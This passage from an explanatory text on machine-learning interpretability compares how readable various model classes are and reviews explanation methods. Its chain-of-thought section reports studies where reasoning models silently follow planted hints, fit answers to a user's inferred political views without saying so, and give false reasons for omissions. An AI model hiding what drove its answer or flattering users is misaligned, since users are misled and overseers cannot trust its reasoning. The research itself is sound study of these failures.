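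Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper proposes correcting a linear model's weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the inputs, a table of how each pair of inputs varies together. With a single output, the result is proportional to the covariance of each input with the model's output. In the two-sensor example, the correction rightly gives x₂ a value of zero and x₁ a nonzero value. Brain researchers now use it in applied work such as *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. The correction requires the data as well as the model, so someone with access to the mapping alone could not calculate it.

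### Regression with many terms

A plain weighted sum loses little interpretability as it grows. In a formula with 10,000 inputs, the analyst can still learn the exact effect of the 7,000th by looking up its weight. But she can no longer see how the formula behaves as a whole. With three weights, she noticed that the bank would lend to someone with no income, and she is unlikely to notice anything similar among 10,000.

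Products do more harm than size. Statisticians call a model linear if its output is a weighted sum of terms, and the terms may themselves be products or squares of the inputs. With thirty inputs and a term for every pair, a model that is linear in this sense has 465 weights, and a one-unit rise in input 7 changes the output by

w₇ + w₇,₁x₁ + w₇,₂x₂ + … ,

with one term for each of the other 29 inputs, so the effect of input 7 has no fixed size or sign.

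Logistic regression ends by converting a sum to a probability, and equal changes in the sum can change the probability by different amounts. An extra point raises the probability from 50 to 73 per cent for someone who starts at zero, but only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent for someone who starts at four. The analyst can allow for this with a small table or graph. If the bank approves everyone above a fixed probability, she can ignore the conversion, since a cut-off on the probability is also a cut-off on the sum.

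Analysis of variance is a surprising entry on the list, because researchers mostly use it to test whether the averages of several groups differ, and not to make decisions about individuals. It does contain a model. The predicted value for a case is an overall average plus an adjustment for each group the case belongs to, which amounts to a linear regression with yes/no inputs. With two factors, say home ownership and employment, the prediction is

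average + ownership effect + employment effect + effect of the combination.

An analyst can study an analysis of variance as easily as the loan formula when it includes few combinations of factors. If the model includes every combination, each yes/no factor doubles the number of terms, so ten factors give 1,024. Thirty give about a billion, which makes the model as hard to study as the billion-row table.

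### Decision trees

A small decision tree is perhaps the easiest model to read. A tree with three levels of tests has seven tests and eight leaves, the end points that hold the outputs, and all of it fits on a postcard. Each leaf is a rule in plain words that an analyst can follow without arithmetic, such as "refuse applicants with more than two late payments and income below $40,000".

A full decision tree with twenty levels has 1,048,576 leaves, but each applicant passes through only twenty tests. The analyst can therefore give a complete and exact account of a single decision in about a minute. She can't survey the whole tree, because an input may appear in thousands of places with different cut-offs. To learn what income does in general, she has to find every test that uses it and work out which applicants reach that test. Even finding out what would reverse one refusal can be hard, because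 a different result near the top sends the applicant into a part of the tree unrelated to the original path.

Decision trees trained on real data can have thousands of nodes. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) compared the sizes of several kinds of model on three public datasets: COMPAS (reoffending), Adult (income) and German (credit). The trees grown by a standard algorithm had an average of 779, 5,101 and 329 nodes respectively, counting both tests and leaves, while logistic regression needed 6, 12 and 20 weights. Jo and colleagues call this measure decision complexity and define it as the minimum number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. By that definition, they should count only the nodes on one path. A tree with 5,101 nodes has 2,551 leaves, and if it were evenly balanced, a case would pass through only eleven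 or twelve tests. Their figures instead count every node in the tree. That count is more useful for judging whether a system is interpretable under the definition used here, but it makes a single decision look far harder to follow than it is.

A model can also be harder to understand when its form doesn't suit the rule it encodes. Suppose the bank wants a tree that reproduces the loan formula exactly for applicants with zero to four late payments and zero to nine whole years at their address. The tree could branch on late payments, then on years, and then compare income with a cut-off of (5 + 3 × late payments − years) ÷ 2. This cut-off is above zero for 43 of the 50 combinations, so the tree needs 43 separate tests on income. No part of the tree shows that $15,000 of income makes up for a late payment. An analyst could work that out by comparing cut-offs across branches, but she would have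 to think of doing so.

### Support vector machines and clustering

A support vector machine sorts cases into two classes. Training looks for a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between the classes, and the boundary ends up depending on only some of the training cases, the support vectors. To classify a new case x, the machine computes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

and picks the class by the sign. Here xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to its class, and training sets the positive numbers αᵢ and the constant b. The function k, the kernel, measures how similar two cases are.

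With a linear kernel, k(xᵢ, x) multiplies each input of one case by the same input of the other and adds up the results. The sum can then be rearranged into

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ

and xᵢⱼ is the value of input j in support vector i. The support vectors drop out, and what remains is one weight per input. The analyst can study this model exactly as she studied the loan formula, with the same cautions about reading weights as importance.

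The most common alternative is the radial kernel,

k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²),

where ‖xᵢ − x‖ is the distance between the cases and γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Every input sits inside the same exponential, so no rearrangement will separate them. The nearest thing to a weight is the rate at which f changes with input j:

∂f/∂xⱼ = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢⱼ − xⱼ) exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²).

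In a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the effect of changing a feature depends on the position of x relative to every support vector, and even the sign of the effect can change. For example, a machine with income as its only input, γ = 0.1 and b = 0 might have an approved support vector at an income of 4 with α = 2, and refused ones at 0 and 8 with α = 1 each. Its score rises from −0.6 to 1.6 as income goes from 0 to 4, then falls back to −0.6 as income goes from 4 to 8. No single weight can describe the effect of income here, because the weight would have to be positive below 4 and negative above it.

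With one or two inputs, the analyst can plot the boundary and see all of this, but with twenty she has only the list of support vectors. In the experiments of Jo and colleagues, radial machines kept an average of 3,255 support vectors on COMPAS, 10,542 on Adult and 454 on German. If the training sets were the size implied by their nearest-neighbour counts, that is between 47 and 70 per cent of the training cases. The analyst could partly follow the decision for one applicant by picking out the few support vectors that contribute most, but she could not work out how the model behaves in general.

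Doran and colleagues say that support vector machines "and other linear classifiers" are interpretable insofar as the position of a case relative to the boundary defines its class. The word "other" suggests that they meant support vector machines with a linear kernel. But their list of examples includes support vector machines without restriction and makes only clustering depend on the kernel, when that condition should apply to both.

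Clustering sorts cases into groups without learning from known answers. In the simplest method, k-means, each group has a centre, and a new case joins the group with the nearest centre. The analyst can read the centres as typical customers, for instance someone with an income of $80,000 and no late payments. The boundary between two groups is flat because the squares of the inputs cancel when one compares the distances to the two centres, so plain k-means is a set of linear classifiers.

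With a radial kernel, the method has no centre that anyone could describe as a customer. It measures how close a case is to a group by adding up the case's similarity to every member. A person can completely understand the short radial formula. If that makes the kernel interpretable, Doran and colleagues' condition is too weak, since a sum over 10,000 members is no easier to study than 10,000 support vectors. They presumably meant something stronger, such as a kernel for which the groups have a short description in terms of the inputs. With any kernel, the method outputs only a group number, and the analyst supplies any label, such as "cautious savers".

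### One curve per input

Generalised additive models are not on Doran and colleagues' list, but they fit the definition better than most of the models that are. They keep the sum of a linear model and replace each weight by a curve:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D).

In a loan model of this kind, the curve for late payments might give 0 points for none, −3 for one, −5 for two and −6 for three. The first late payment then lowers the score by three points and the third by only one. The analyst can read this from a graph without knowing anything else about the applicant. She can still work out trade-offs, but they now depend on the applicant's starting values.

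In practice the curves are often step functions. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that a user can see the entire model by plotting them, and that such a model can be converted into a decision tree with at most one level per input. The choice of form matters because the tree can be much larger. Ten inputs with five steps each require 50 numbers on ten small graphs, while a tree that branches five ways at each of ten levels has 9,765,625 leaves.

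The calculation behind a curve can be as complicated as one likes. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) use a separate small neural network for each input and for selected pairs of inputs. They define an interpretable pricing model as one whose cause and effect people can easily understand, and they explicitly say that nobody needs to know the role of every parameter. This conflicts with Lipton's decomposability, which requires each parameter to have a meaning. Under Doran and colleagues' definition, Laub and colleagues seem to be right, because anyone can plot the single curve of a one-input network as precisely as they need. Studying the parameters as well would add nothing to their understanding of how that input affects the output.

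Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue for more restraint, partly because the curves are not unique. Raising the whole curve for income by 10 points and lowering the one for late payments by 10 leaves every score the same. This is harmless if everyone centres each curve on zero. Overlapping inputs are harder to deal with, for the same reason as in the linear case. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which one input was nearly the square of another and fitted two models, each with only one of the pair. The typical errors were almost identical, at 0.528 and 0.539, though each model made a different input appear to matter. As with suppressors, this is a reason not to treat the curves as findings about the world, but the analyst can still understand either fitted model.

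Interactions between inputs make an additive model's mapping harder to understand. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) counts them among the main limitations of additive models. An analyst can still read a term for two inputs as a coloured map, but she can no longer read either input's own curve in isolation. Zhang and colleagues give the example min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, in which both individual curves slope downwards but raising the smaller input raises the output, because the joint term outweighs that input's curve. An analyst can manage a few such maps but not hundreds, and a term for three inputs doesn't fit on a flat map.

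### Nearest neighbours and forests

A nearest-neighbour model has no weights, since it copies the majority answer among the most similar past cases. The analyst can explain a refusal by showing the files of the five most similar past applicants, three of whom defaulted, and that explanation is the actual calculation. But the only complete description of the mapping is the distance measure and the full archive of past cases, which held 22,621 cases on the Adult dataset. According to Jo and colleagues, people can reason about such a model near a given case but cannot comprehend its overall behaviour on a large dataset.

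Measuring distance involves an easily missed choice of units. Suppose a new applicant has an income of $50,000 and no late payments. One past applicant earned $50,500, had four late payments and defaulted. Another earned $52,000, had none and repaid. If the bank records income in dollars, the defaulter is closer, because the income gaps of 500 and 2,000 far outweigh the four late payments. If it records income in tens of thousands of dollars, those gaps shrink to 0.05 and 0.2, the late payments dominate, and the customer who repaid is closer. The change of units therefore reverses the decision. It can affect clustering in the same way, but it leaves the scores from a given linear formula unchanged if the weight is adjusted to match.

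To let a user study this mapping, as the definition requires, the bank would have to show her the records of its past customers. A support vector machine with a radial kernel has the same problem, since its support vectors are also training cases.

A random forest trains many trees, each on a different random sample of the cases, and combines their outputs by vote or average. The forests of 100 trees that Jo and colleagues grew had 59,126 nodes on COMPAS, 273,861 on Adult and 17,956 on German. To trace one decision on Adult, an analyst would have to follow 100 paths of perhaps ten or eleven tests each. Those thousand-plus tests would take her an afternoon, and she might then know that 57 trees voted to approve and 43 to refuse. No single path among the 57 explains the approval. To reverse it, she would have to find a change that moves a net eight votes or more to refusal, and a change that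 moves some trees toward refusal may move others toward approval. Jo and colleagues conclude that people cannot interpret a random forest either as a whole or for a single case.

A forest of deep trees is not interpretable by this definition, but a forest whose trees each have only one test is. Each of these trees depends on a single input, so an analyst can add up all the trees that test income into one step function, all those that test late payments into another, and so on. A forest of 10,000 such trees is a generalised additive model, and the analyst can plot it with one graph per input.

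### What the class name leaves open

A year before Doran and colleagues published their list, Lipton denied that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, since a model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The counts in Jo and colleagues' study give this some support. Their small neural networks had 700 connections on COMPAS and 1,300 on Adult, fewer than the nodes in the trees, though on German the trees were much smaller. Jo and colleagues nevertheless judged the trees easier for a person to simulate on all three datasets. This seems reasonable, because an analyst can read the test at each node of a tree but usually cannot interpret a single connection in a network. Judging a model's transparency therefore requires looking at what its parts do as well as how many it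 has.

A model's class determines the form of its calculation, and so which questions are easy to answer. In a plain weighted sum, a user can read an input's effect from one number, and in a tree, a user can follow a case along one path. The class doesn't determine the number of terms, whether inputs interact, or whether their names mean anything to the user. The loan formula is linear, but so is a sum of 465 terms that includes the product of every pair of thirty inputs. A forest may be simple enough to draw as ten graphs, or it may have a quarter of a million nodes. Users therefore need to examine the particular model before calling it interpretable because it is linear or opaque because it is a forest.

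The table shows whether each class of model meets the definition, assuming the inputs have clear names and the user is a trained analyst. The definition sets no limit on size, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| Model | What a user can study | What breaks understanding | At what size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression; linear support vector machine | The exact effect of any change on the score, and the trade-offs between inputs | Products of inputs; overlapping inputs, if she reads weights as importance | A few dozen weights for a view of the whole; thousands for questions about one input |
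| Analysis of variance | The adjustment for each group | Effects of combinations | About five yes/no factors with all combinations (32 terms) |
| Decision tree | The full path for one case; every rule, if the tree is small | The same input in many branches with different cut-offs | A few dozen leaves for the whole; one path stays readable at twenty levels |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | The support vectors that count most for one case | No weight per input; effects that change sign | More than two inputs, unless there are very few support vectors |
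| Clustering | The centre of each group, in plain k-means | A kernel that leaves no centre to write down | A few dozen centres; with a radial kernel, as for the radial machine |
| Generalised additive model | One exact curve per input | Terms for several inputs at once | A few dozen curves; a handful of pairs; any term for three inputs |
| Nearest neighbours | The past cases behind one decision | No description shorter than the archive | More than two or three inputs and a few dozen cases |
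| Random forest | Each tree's path for one case | Votes that no single path explains | A handful of trees, unless each has only one test |

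## Systems that explain their outputs without revealing the mapping

A bank whose model is a decision forest with a quarter of a million nodes can still send each applicant a letter that gives reasons for its decision. The letter doesn't make the model easier to study, but the applicant can use the reasons to think about the decision. Doran and colleagues call a system comprehensible if it gives its users this kind of help.

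### What a comprehensible system has to emit

Such a system emits symbols, like the words in the letter, along with its output. The user has to connect them herself, using background knowledge that she often could not spell out. Some users will accept almost any link between the symbols, while others are satisfied only under tight assumptions.

The definition does not specify where the symbols come from. Suppose the bank trains a second model on its old refusal letters, and this model writes "too many late payments" to applicants whose files resemble those of earlier applicants. The applicants can relate those words to their files and to the refusal, so the system seems to count as comprehensible. Yet the words may have no connection to the forest's calculation. Besold and Uckelman use "communicating black box" for a comprehensible system whose workings remain hidden.

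Doran and colleagues give two examples. The first is t-SNE, a method that draws each case as a dot on a flat map and places similar cases close together. The map shows a user which cases resemble each other, but it contains no weights or tests. The second is a picture of the image patterns that make a unit in a neural network respond. This picture comes from the network's workings, but it covers only one unit at a time.

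The idea echoes a scale that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed in 1988. As Besold and Uckelman describe it, a weak learning system predicts better as it gets more data. A strong one also presents its learned hypotheses in symbols. An ultra-strong one presents them so well that a person who works with it does better than someone who has only studied the training data. Michie therefore required the symbols to express what the system had learned and, at the highest level, to improve people's performance. The 2017 definition kept the symbols but dropped both requirements.

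### The doctor's two accounts

In their 2017 paper, Doran and colleagues describe a doctor who gives her patient a few indicators and gives her colleague technical reasoning to check. The example shows why someone might want symbols without the mapping. They write that most people think of a doctor as a kind of black box.

A doctor's explanation to a patient may be deliberately incomplete. Doran and colleagues leave completeness out of the traits that an explainable system should have, and they doubt that it is always desirable. A doctor may build on a patient's partly mistaken ideas about the body, or omit worrying details that don't affect the treatment.

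Many AI systems' explanations are harder to check than a doctor's. A doctor can give a patient a simple explanation and a colleague a technical one, and the patient's version summarizes reasoning that the colleague could examine. When a random forest or a large neural network produces a short explanation, there may be no technical account that anyone can follow, so nobody can check the explanation as a colleague could check the doctor's.

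### Three methods and one small function

Researchers have developed methods that produce symbols for almost any trained model, usually a list of inputs with a number for each. A function with two inputs is enough to show how they work. Suppose a lender's hidden model computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂,

where x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a job and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if she has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if she does not) and 0 if not. The lender approves when f is 1, so an applicant needs both.

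A saliency map marks the parts of an input that influence the output, typically by colouring the pixels of an image. One way to make such a map is to calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input. For the lender's model, the rates are

∂f/∂x₁ = x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁.

For an applicant with a job and no guarantor, at (1, 0), the rates are 0 and 1, so only the guarantor seems to matter. For one with a guarantor and no job, at (0, 1), they are 1 and 0, so only the job seems to matter. Each result correctly shows the applicant what she lacks, but neither reveals that the model multiplies its inputs. For someone with no job and no guarantor, at (0, 0), both rates are zero, so her map would be blank even though she would get the loan if she found both.

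*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) describes another way to make a saliency map, which is to cover parts of the input one at a time and record how the output changes. If covering an input means setting it to zero, the applicant at (1, 0) gets a blank map, because her output is zero whichever input is covered, whereas the gradient marked her guarantor. The maps differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small change, while covering measures the effect of removing what is there.

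LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a local surrogate, which imitates the original model only near one input. It works in five steps:

1. Take the input whose output needs explaining.
2. Make many altered versions of it, for instance by deleting words from a text or blanking out patches of a photograph.
3. Run the original model on every version.
4. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the original input.
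5. Fit a linear model with few inputs to the results, and report its weights.

LIME never uses the original model's parameters, so it works on any classifier that someone can run. Suppose it explains the decision at (1, 0) by shifting the two inputs by random amounts *a* and *b*, which are independent and centred on zero. The lender's model then returns

f(1 + a, b) = b + ab.

The best linear fit is *b*, so LIME gives the job a weight of 0 and the guarantor a weight of 1, matching the gradient. If the shifts have a standard deviation σ and all versions count equally, the surrogate accounts for 1/(1 + σ²) of the variation in the output, which is 99 per cent when σ = 0.1 and half when σ = 1. The surrogate becomes less accurate with larger shifts away from the applicant, but the weights stay the same, so a user who sees only the weights cannot tell how much to trust them.

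SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in a set S have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. Starting with S empty, the method adds the inputs to S one at a time, records how much v(S) changes with each, and averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

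Suppose a system outputs 1 for applicants who have both a job and a guarantor, and 0 for everyone else. If half of all applicants have a job and, independently, half have a guarantor, the average output is ¼. For an applicant with a job but no guarantor, revealing the job first raises the expected output from ¼ to ½, and then revealing the missing guarantor lowers it to 0. In the other order, revealing the missing guarantor lowers it from ¼ to 0, and revealing the job changes nothing. The job's Shapley value is the average of its two effects, ¼ and 0, which is ⅛. The guarantor's is the average of −½ and −¼, which is −⅜. The two values sum to −¼, the difference between this applicant's output and the average.

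| Job, guarantor | Output | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | ⅜, ⅜ |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | ⅛, −⅜ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | −⅜, ⅛ |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | −⅛, −⅛ |

No single row of the table identifies the mapping. The weighted sum −¼ + ¼x₁ + ¾x₂ also gives an output of 0 at (1, 0), with Shapley values of ⅛ and −⅜, so an applicant who receives those numbers can't tell whether the lender multiplies or adds. The gradient can mislead her even more. The function x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂² has the same outputs and gradients as the lender's model at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its output for an applicant with both a job and a guarantor is 1 − 1 = 0. A lender using this function would refuse everyone, yet applicants with only a job or only a guarantor would conclude from their gradients that only the one they lacked mattered.

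Someone with all four rows could work out that the inputs interact, since a job's Shapley value is ⅛ without a guarantor and ⅜ with one. But with thirty yes/no inputs, there would be over a billion rows, as many as in the lookup table that nobody could study. An exact Shapley value for one applicant also involves v(S) for each of the 2³⁰ sets of inputs, so the software often estimates it.

### Written reasoning

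Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles a technical account, but it is an output of the network and does not show the parameters that produced it. It is also an input, because the model computes each new word from the words before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. One way to test this is to plant something in the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with twelve reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad academic test and 198 from a set of graduate-level science problems. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. The hints included claims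 that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

The five hints that consisted of added text led models to switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters hardly predicted it. The rate was 79.4 per cent for the hint involving a stolen answer key, 53.9 per cent for the one involving a professor, and 35.5 per cent for the one involving the model's supposed earlier answer.

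These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young also used a classifier that first accepted any text containing certain key phrases, then sent the rest to a panel of three other models. This classifier gave a rate of 82.6 per cent overall. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent from Sonnet. Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the key phrases showed only that the reasoning mentioned it. No person labelled a sample to check which was right. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint. Chance changes would lower the rate most for the hint that gave a supposed earlier answer, because it changed the fewest answers of the five hints.

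A user may not see the reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, tests whether, when the two differ, the hint words are almost always in the reasoning and not in the answer.

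An assistant that searches a user's mail or files can also pick up cues that nobody put in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied this in fifteen models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, the model received evidence of the user's political leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, and it arrived either in the user's message or through a software tool.

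Their measure requires the reasoning to record a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, which is stricter than checking for mentions. Among answers that matched the preference, all fifteen models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the message, and less often with raw material than with a summary. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The eleven models that took a separate reading test all identified the preference from the evidence with more than 80 per cent accuracy, so failure to read the evidence is unlikely to explain the gap. A system prompt announcing that the reasoning was monitored changed the gap by at most 7 points in any model.

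With only two sides to choose from, some answers would match the user's preference even if the preference had no effect. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the same model, without the evidence, had not committed to a side. Still, their rates count all answers that agree with the preference, including some that it may not have caused.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that written reasoning can steer a model's answer. They asked three models for lists that almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a sentence into the reasoning that told the model to avoid that item, and let the model continue as though it had written the sentence. The share of lists containing the item fell from over 99 per cent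 to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the sentence.

When Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had left the item out, the replies were much less informative. When the planted reason was extreme, such as hatred of humans, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1.0 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 17.9 per cent. When the reason was plausible, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientists, the rates were 14.2, 35.3 and 70.9 per cent. Typical replies gave other reasons, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists. The researchers apparently asked the follow-up question for every list with planted text, even when the list still contained the item and there was no omission to explain. This may have lowered the rates. Because these explanations were given after the answer, their disclosure rates are not directly comparable with those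 for reasoning written before it.

### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging reasoning by whether it mentions a hint. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so any short text about it has to leave things out, and reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. On three small models, they found that at least 80 per cent of the answers changed by a hint came with reasoning that did not mention it. They then tested whether that reasoning still contributed to the answer.

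In one test, they replaced the whole text with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of the cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. In another, they removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning that the model had written under its influence. Let *x* be the question, *c* the reasoning the model writes without the hint, *cₕ* the reasoning it writes with the hint, and *p* the probability that it gives to the hinted answer. The effect that passes through the text is the average of

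p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

Text that never mentioned the professor still carried part of the professor hint's influence. This effect was reliably different from zero in every combination of the three models and three sets of questions.

They also generated 128 answers per question to see whether any would mention the hint. For one model, Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of sixteen texts mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent, but for the other two it stayed below half. When the hints were hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, generating more answers hardly helped. Only 36 per cent of the mentions their automatic judge reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. The results of the dots test held up when they kept only texts with no hint words.

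Omitting a cause can mislead a user who wants to understand the mapping, even though Zaman and Srivastava are right that it is different from inventing one. If the professor's opinion changed the answer but the text discusses only chemistry, she will wrongly predict that the answer would be the same without the professor. It doesn't help her that one of fifteen other texts would have mentioned him. The omission also doesn't show her how the hint had its effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several possibilities, including an early change in how the model frames the question and a slight bias that builds up almost silently.

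Planted hints are also an artificial test, since the experimenter knows in advance what to look for. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead look for odd behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30. They concluded that the original names had misled the model.

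This is a good explanation because it predicted the effect of a change before anyone made it, but it does not reveal the mapping. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour and expressly exclude the model's internal computation. Their user knows that the names matter in this case, but not what the network's parameters do with them. In reasoning models, the method also found behaviour whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought, including unfaithful reasoning not provoked by a planted hint.

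### Why an explained output is not an understood mapping

A person who understands a mapping can answer general questions about it, which readers of the billion-row table could not do. Even an accurate explanation of one output fits many different mappings, and the answers to these general questions differ between them. Someone who has only the explanation can't tell which of those mappings the system uses, so she can't answer the questions and does not understand the mapping.

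The argument rests mainly on the claim that many different mappings can fit the same explanation. The lender's model supports this claim for gradients and Shapley values, since a weighted sum or a model that refuses everyone can produce the same numbers. Written reasoning may also be inaccurate, but the argument would hold even for a model whose reasoning never omitted a hint.

The bank's linear loan formula is an exception. Its gradient is 2, −3 and 1 for every applicant, and these are the formula's weights. If the analyst knows that the formula is linear, one explanation and one score give her the entire mapping. But this works only because she already knows the form of the calculation, which is part of what the definition requires her to see. A surrogate that matched the original model everywhere would be another exception, at least for questions about outputs, but someone would have to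 establish that it matched. The argument is therefore strongest against local explanations of models whose form the user does not know.

Such explanations can still have value. Whether they are good enough for high-stakes decisions or for legal duties to explain is a separate question. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they are not good enough for high-stakes decisions.

### Páez and the levels of understanding

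Páez, a philosopher, would resist a sharp division between explaining an output and understanding a model. He begins with a distinction from epistemology between understanding why something happened and understanding a system of connected parts. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming, but he does not understand why unless he can say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption as large as Krakatoa's. Answering such questions requires some grasp of how the atmosphere works, so understanding why is a local form of understanding the system.

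Páez applies this to machine learning and concludes that transparency and post-hoc interpretation provide different levels of one kind of understanding. He also argues that understanding can rest partly on falsehoods. An underground railway map distorts distances and tunnel positions, which helps passengers understand the network as long as the lines, stations and intersections are correct. Similarly, a surrogate could help a user understand a neural network if it is as faithful as possible and its limits are clear. He therefore considers surrogates the best available way to understand an opaque model.

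Páez's account is less favourable to the methods people use to explain single decisions. An alarm clock goes off because a circuit has closed, and also because its owner wanted to wake up at seven. Someone can understand the purpose without knowing anything about the circuit. Páez calls this functional understanding, a different and more limited kind that covers what a system is for and how its inputs relate to its decisions. He holds that LIME and saliency maps provide only this kind. A user can form generalisations by changing inputs and watching the outputs, but the evidence for them is very weak, because knowing what would happen in a new case requires knowing how the model works.

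The line between explaining an output and revealing the mapping is hard to draw. LIME fits a linear surrogate, and Páez lists linear approximations among the surrogates he recommends. For the lender's model at (1, 0), the surrogate is accurate to within about one per cent of the variation if the shifts are small, and within that range a user can answer what-if questions correctly with it. It seems arbitrary to deny that this gives the user a little understanding of the mapping. But the user does not know the range in which the surrogate is accurate, since LIME's weights do not include it, whereas a good railway map makes its range obvious.

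If understanding comes in levels, an explanation may give a user some understanding of the mapping near one input and still leave her well short of what Doran and colleagues require. Their phrase "a level of understanding" fits this reading. The definition would then set a threshold. A local surrogate for a model that multiplies two inputs would not meet any threshold that requires the user to know that the model multiplies.

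### When the simpler account is the better one

A patient who asks what is wrong with her usually has no use for the doctor's technical reasoning. Besold and Uckelman give the example of a car that is red because it reflects light of between 625 and 740 nanometres, and also because the dealer had no other colour when the owner bought it. The first explanation is true and may satisfy a physics class, but it explains nothing to someone without the concept of a wavelength. Similarly, the applicant with a job and no guarantor is better off being told to find a guarantor than being given a formula she can't read.

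They set four conditions for an effective explanation from an AI system: the user can understand it and act on it, it is accurate enough, it is true enough, and it leaves the user feeling that her question has been answered. They rank explanations by how close they come to the truth, but don't require complete truth. The story that Zeus throws thunderbolts is a poor explanation of thunder, even if it satisfies a listener's curiosity.

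The last condition is easy to meet by accident. Most people who asked why Einstein was missing from a list would be satisfied with the reply that he overshadows other scientists, although the cause was a planted sentence about hating humans. The recipient can't judge from the reply alone whether it is true enough. Someone has to compare it with the system's workings, or at least run experiments like those that exposed the misleading parameter names.

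### The sense in which the definition is stricter

Doran and colleagues treat interpretation and comprehension as separate notions, so all four combinations are possible. If the bank uses its three-weight formula and prints only "approved" or "refused", the system is interpretable to an analyst who has the formula, but it is not comprehensible because it outputs no symbols beyond the decision. Adding a letter that names late payments makes it both. A forest of deep trees with the same letter is comprehensible but not interpretable, and without the letter it is neither.

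The definition of an interpretable system is stricter than that of a comprehensible system only about the mapping. It requires that the user can see the calculation, work things out from it and understand how it behaves, none of which a comprehensible system has to allow. It doesn't require anything of how the system communicates. A patient with full access to their doctor's technical reasoning might learn less from it than from two plain sentences, and under the definition, that would reflect the patient's expertise.

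A user can also learn more from an interpretable system than from one that only explains its outputs. An analyst with the loan formula can tell an applicant who scored 2 that $15,000 more in income would have raised her score to 5, and can write an equally exact letter to any other applicant. The analyst could not work out the $15,000 figure from ten thousand letters that give only the main reason for each refusal. But she has to write the explanations herself, and to write them well she needs to know which changes an applicant could realistically make, which the formula doesn't contain.

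## The argument for requiring interpretable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should rely on explanations of a black box when a mistake could cost people their freedom or their health. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in May 2019. The argument has three premises:

1. An explanation that is simpler than a black box does not match it everywhere. If it did, it could replace the black box.
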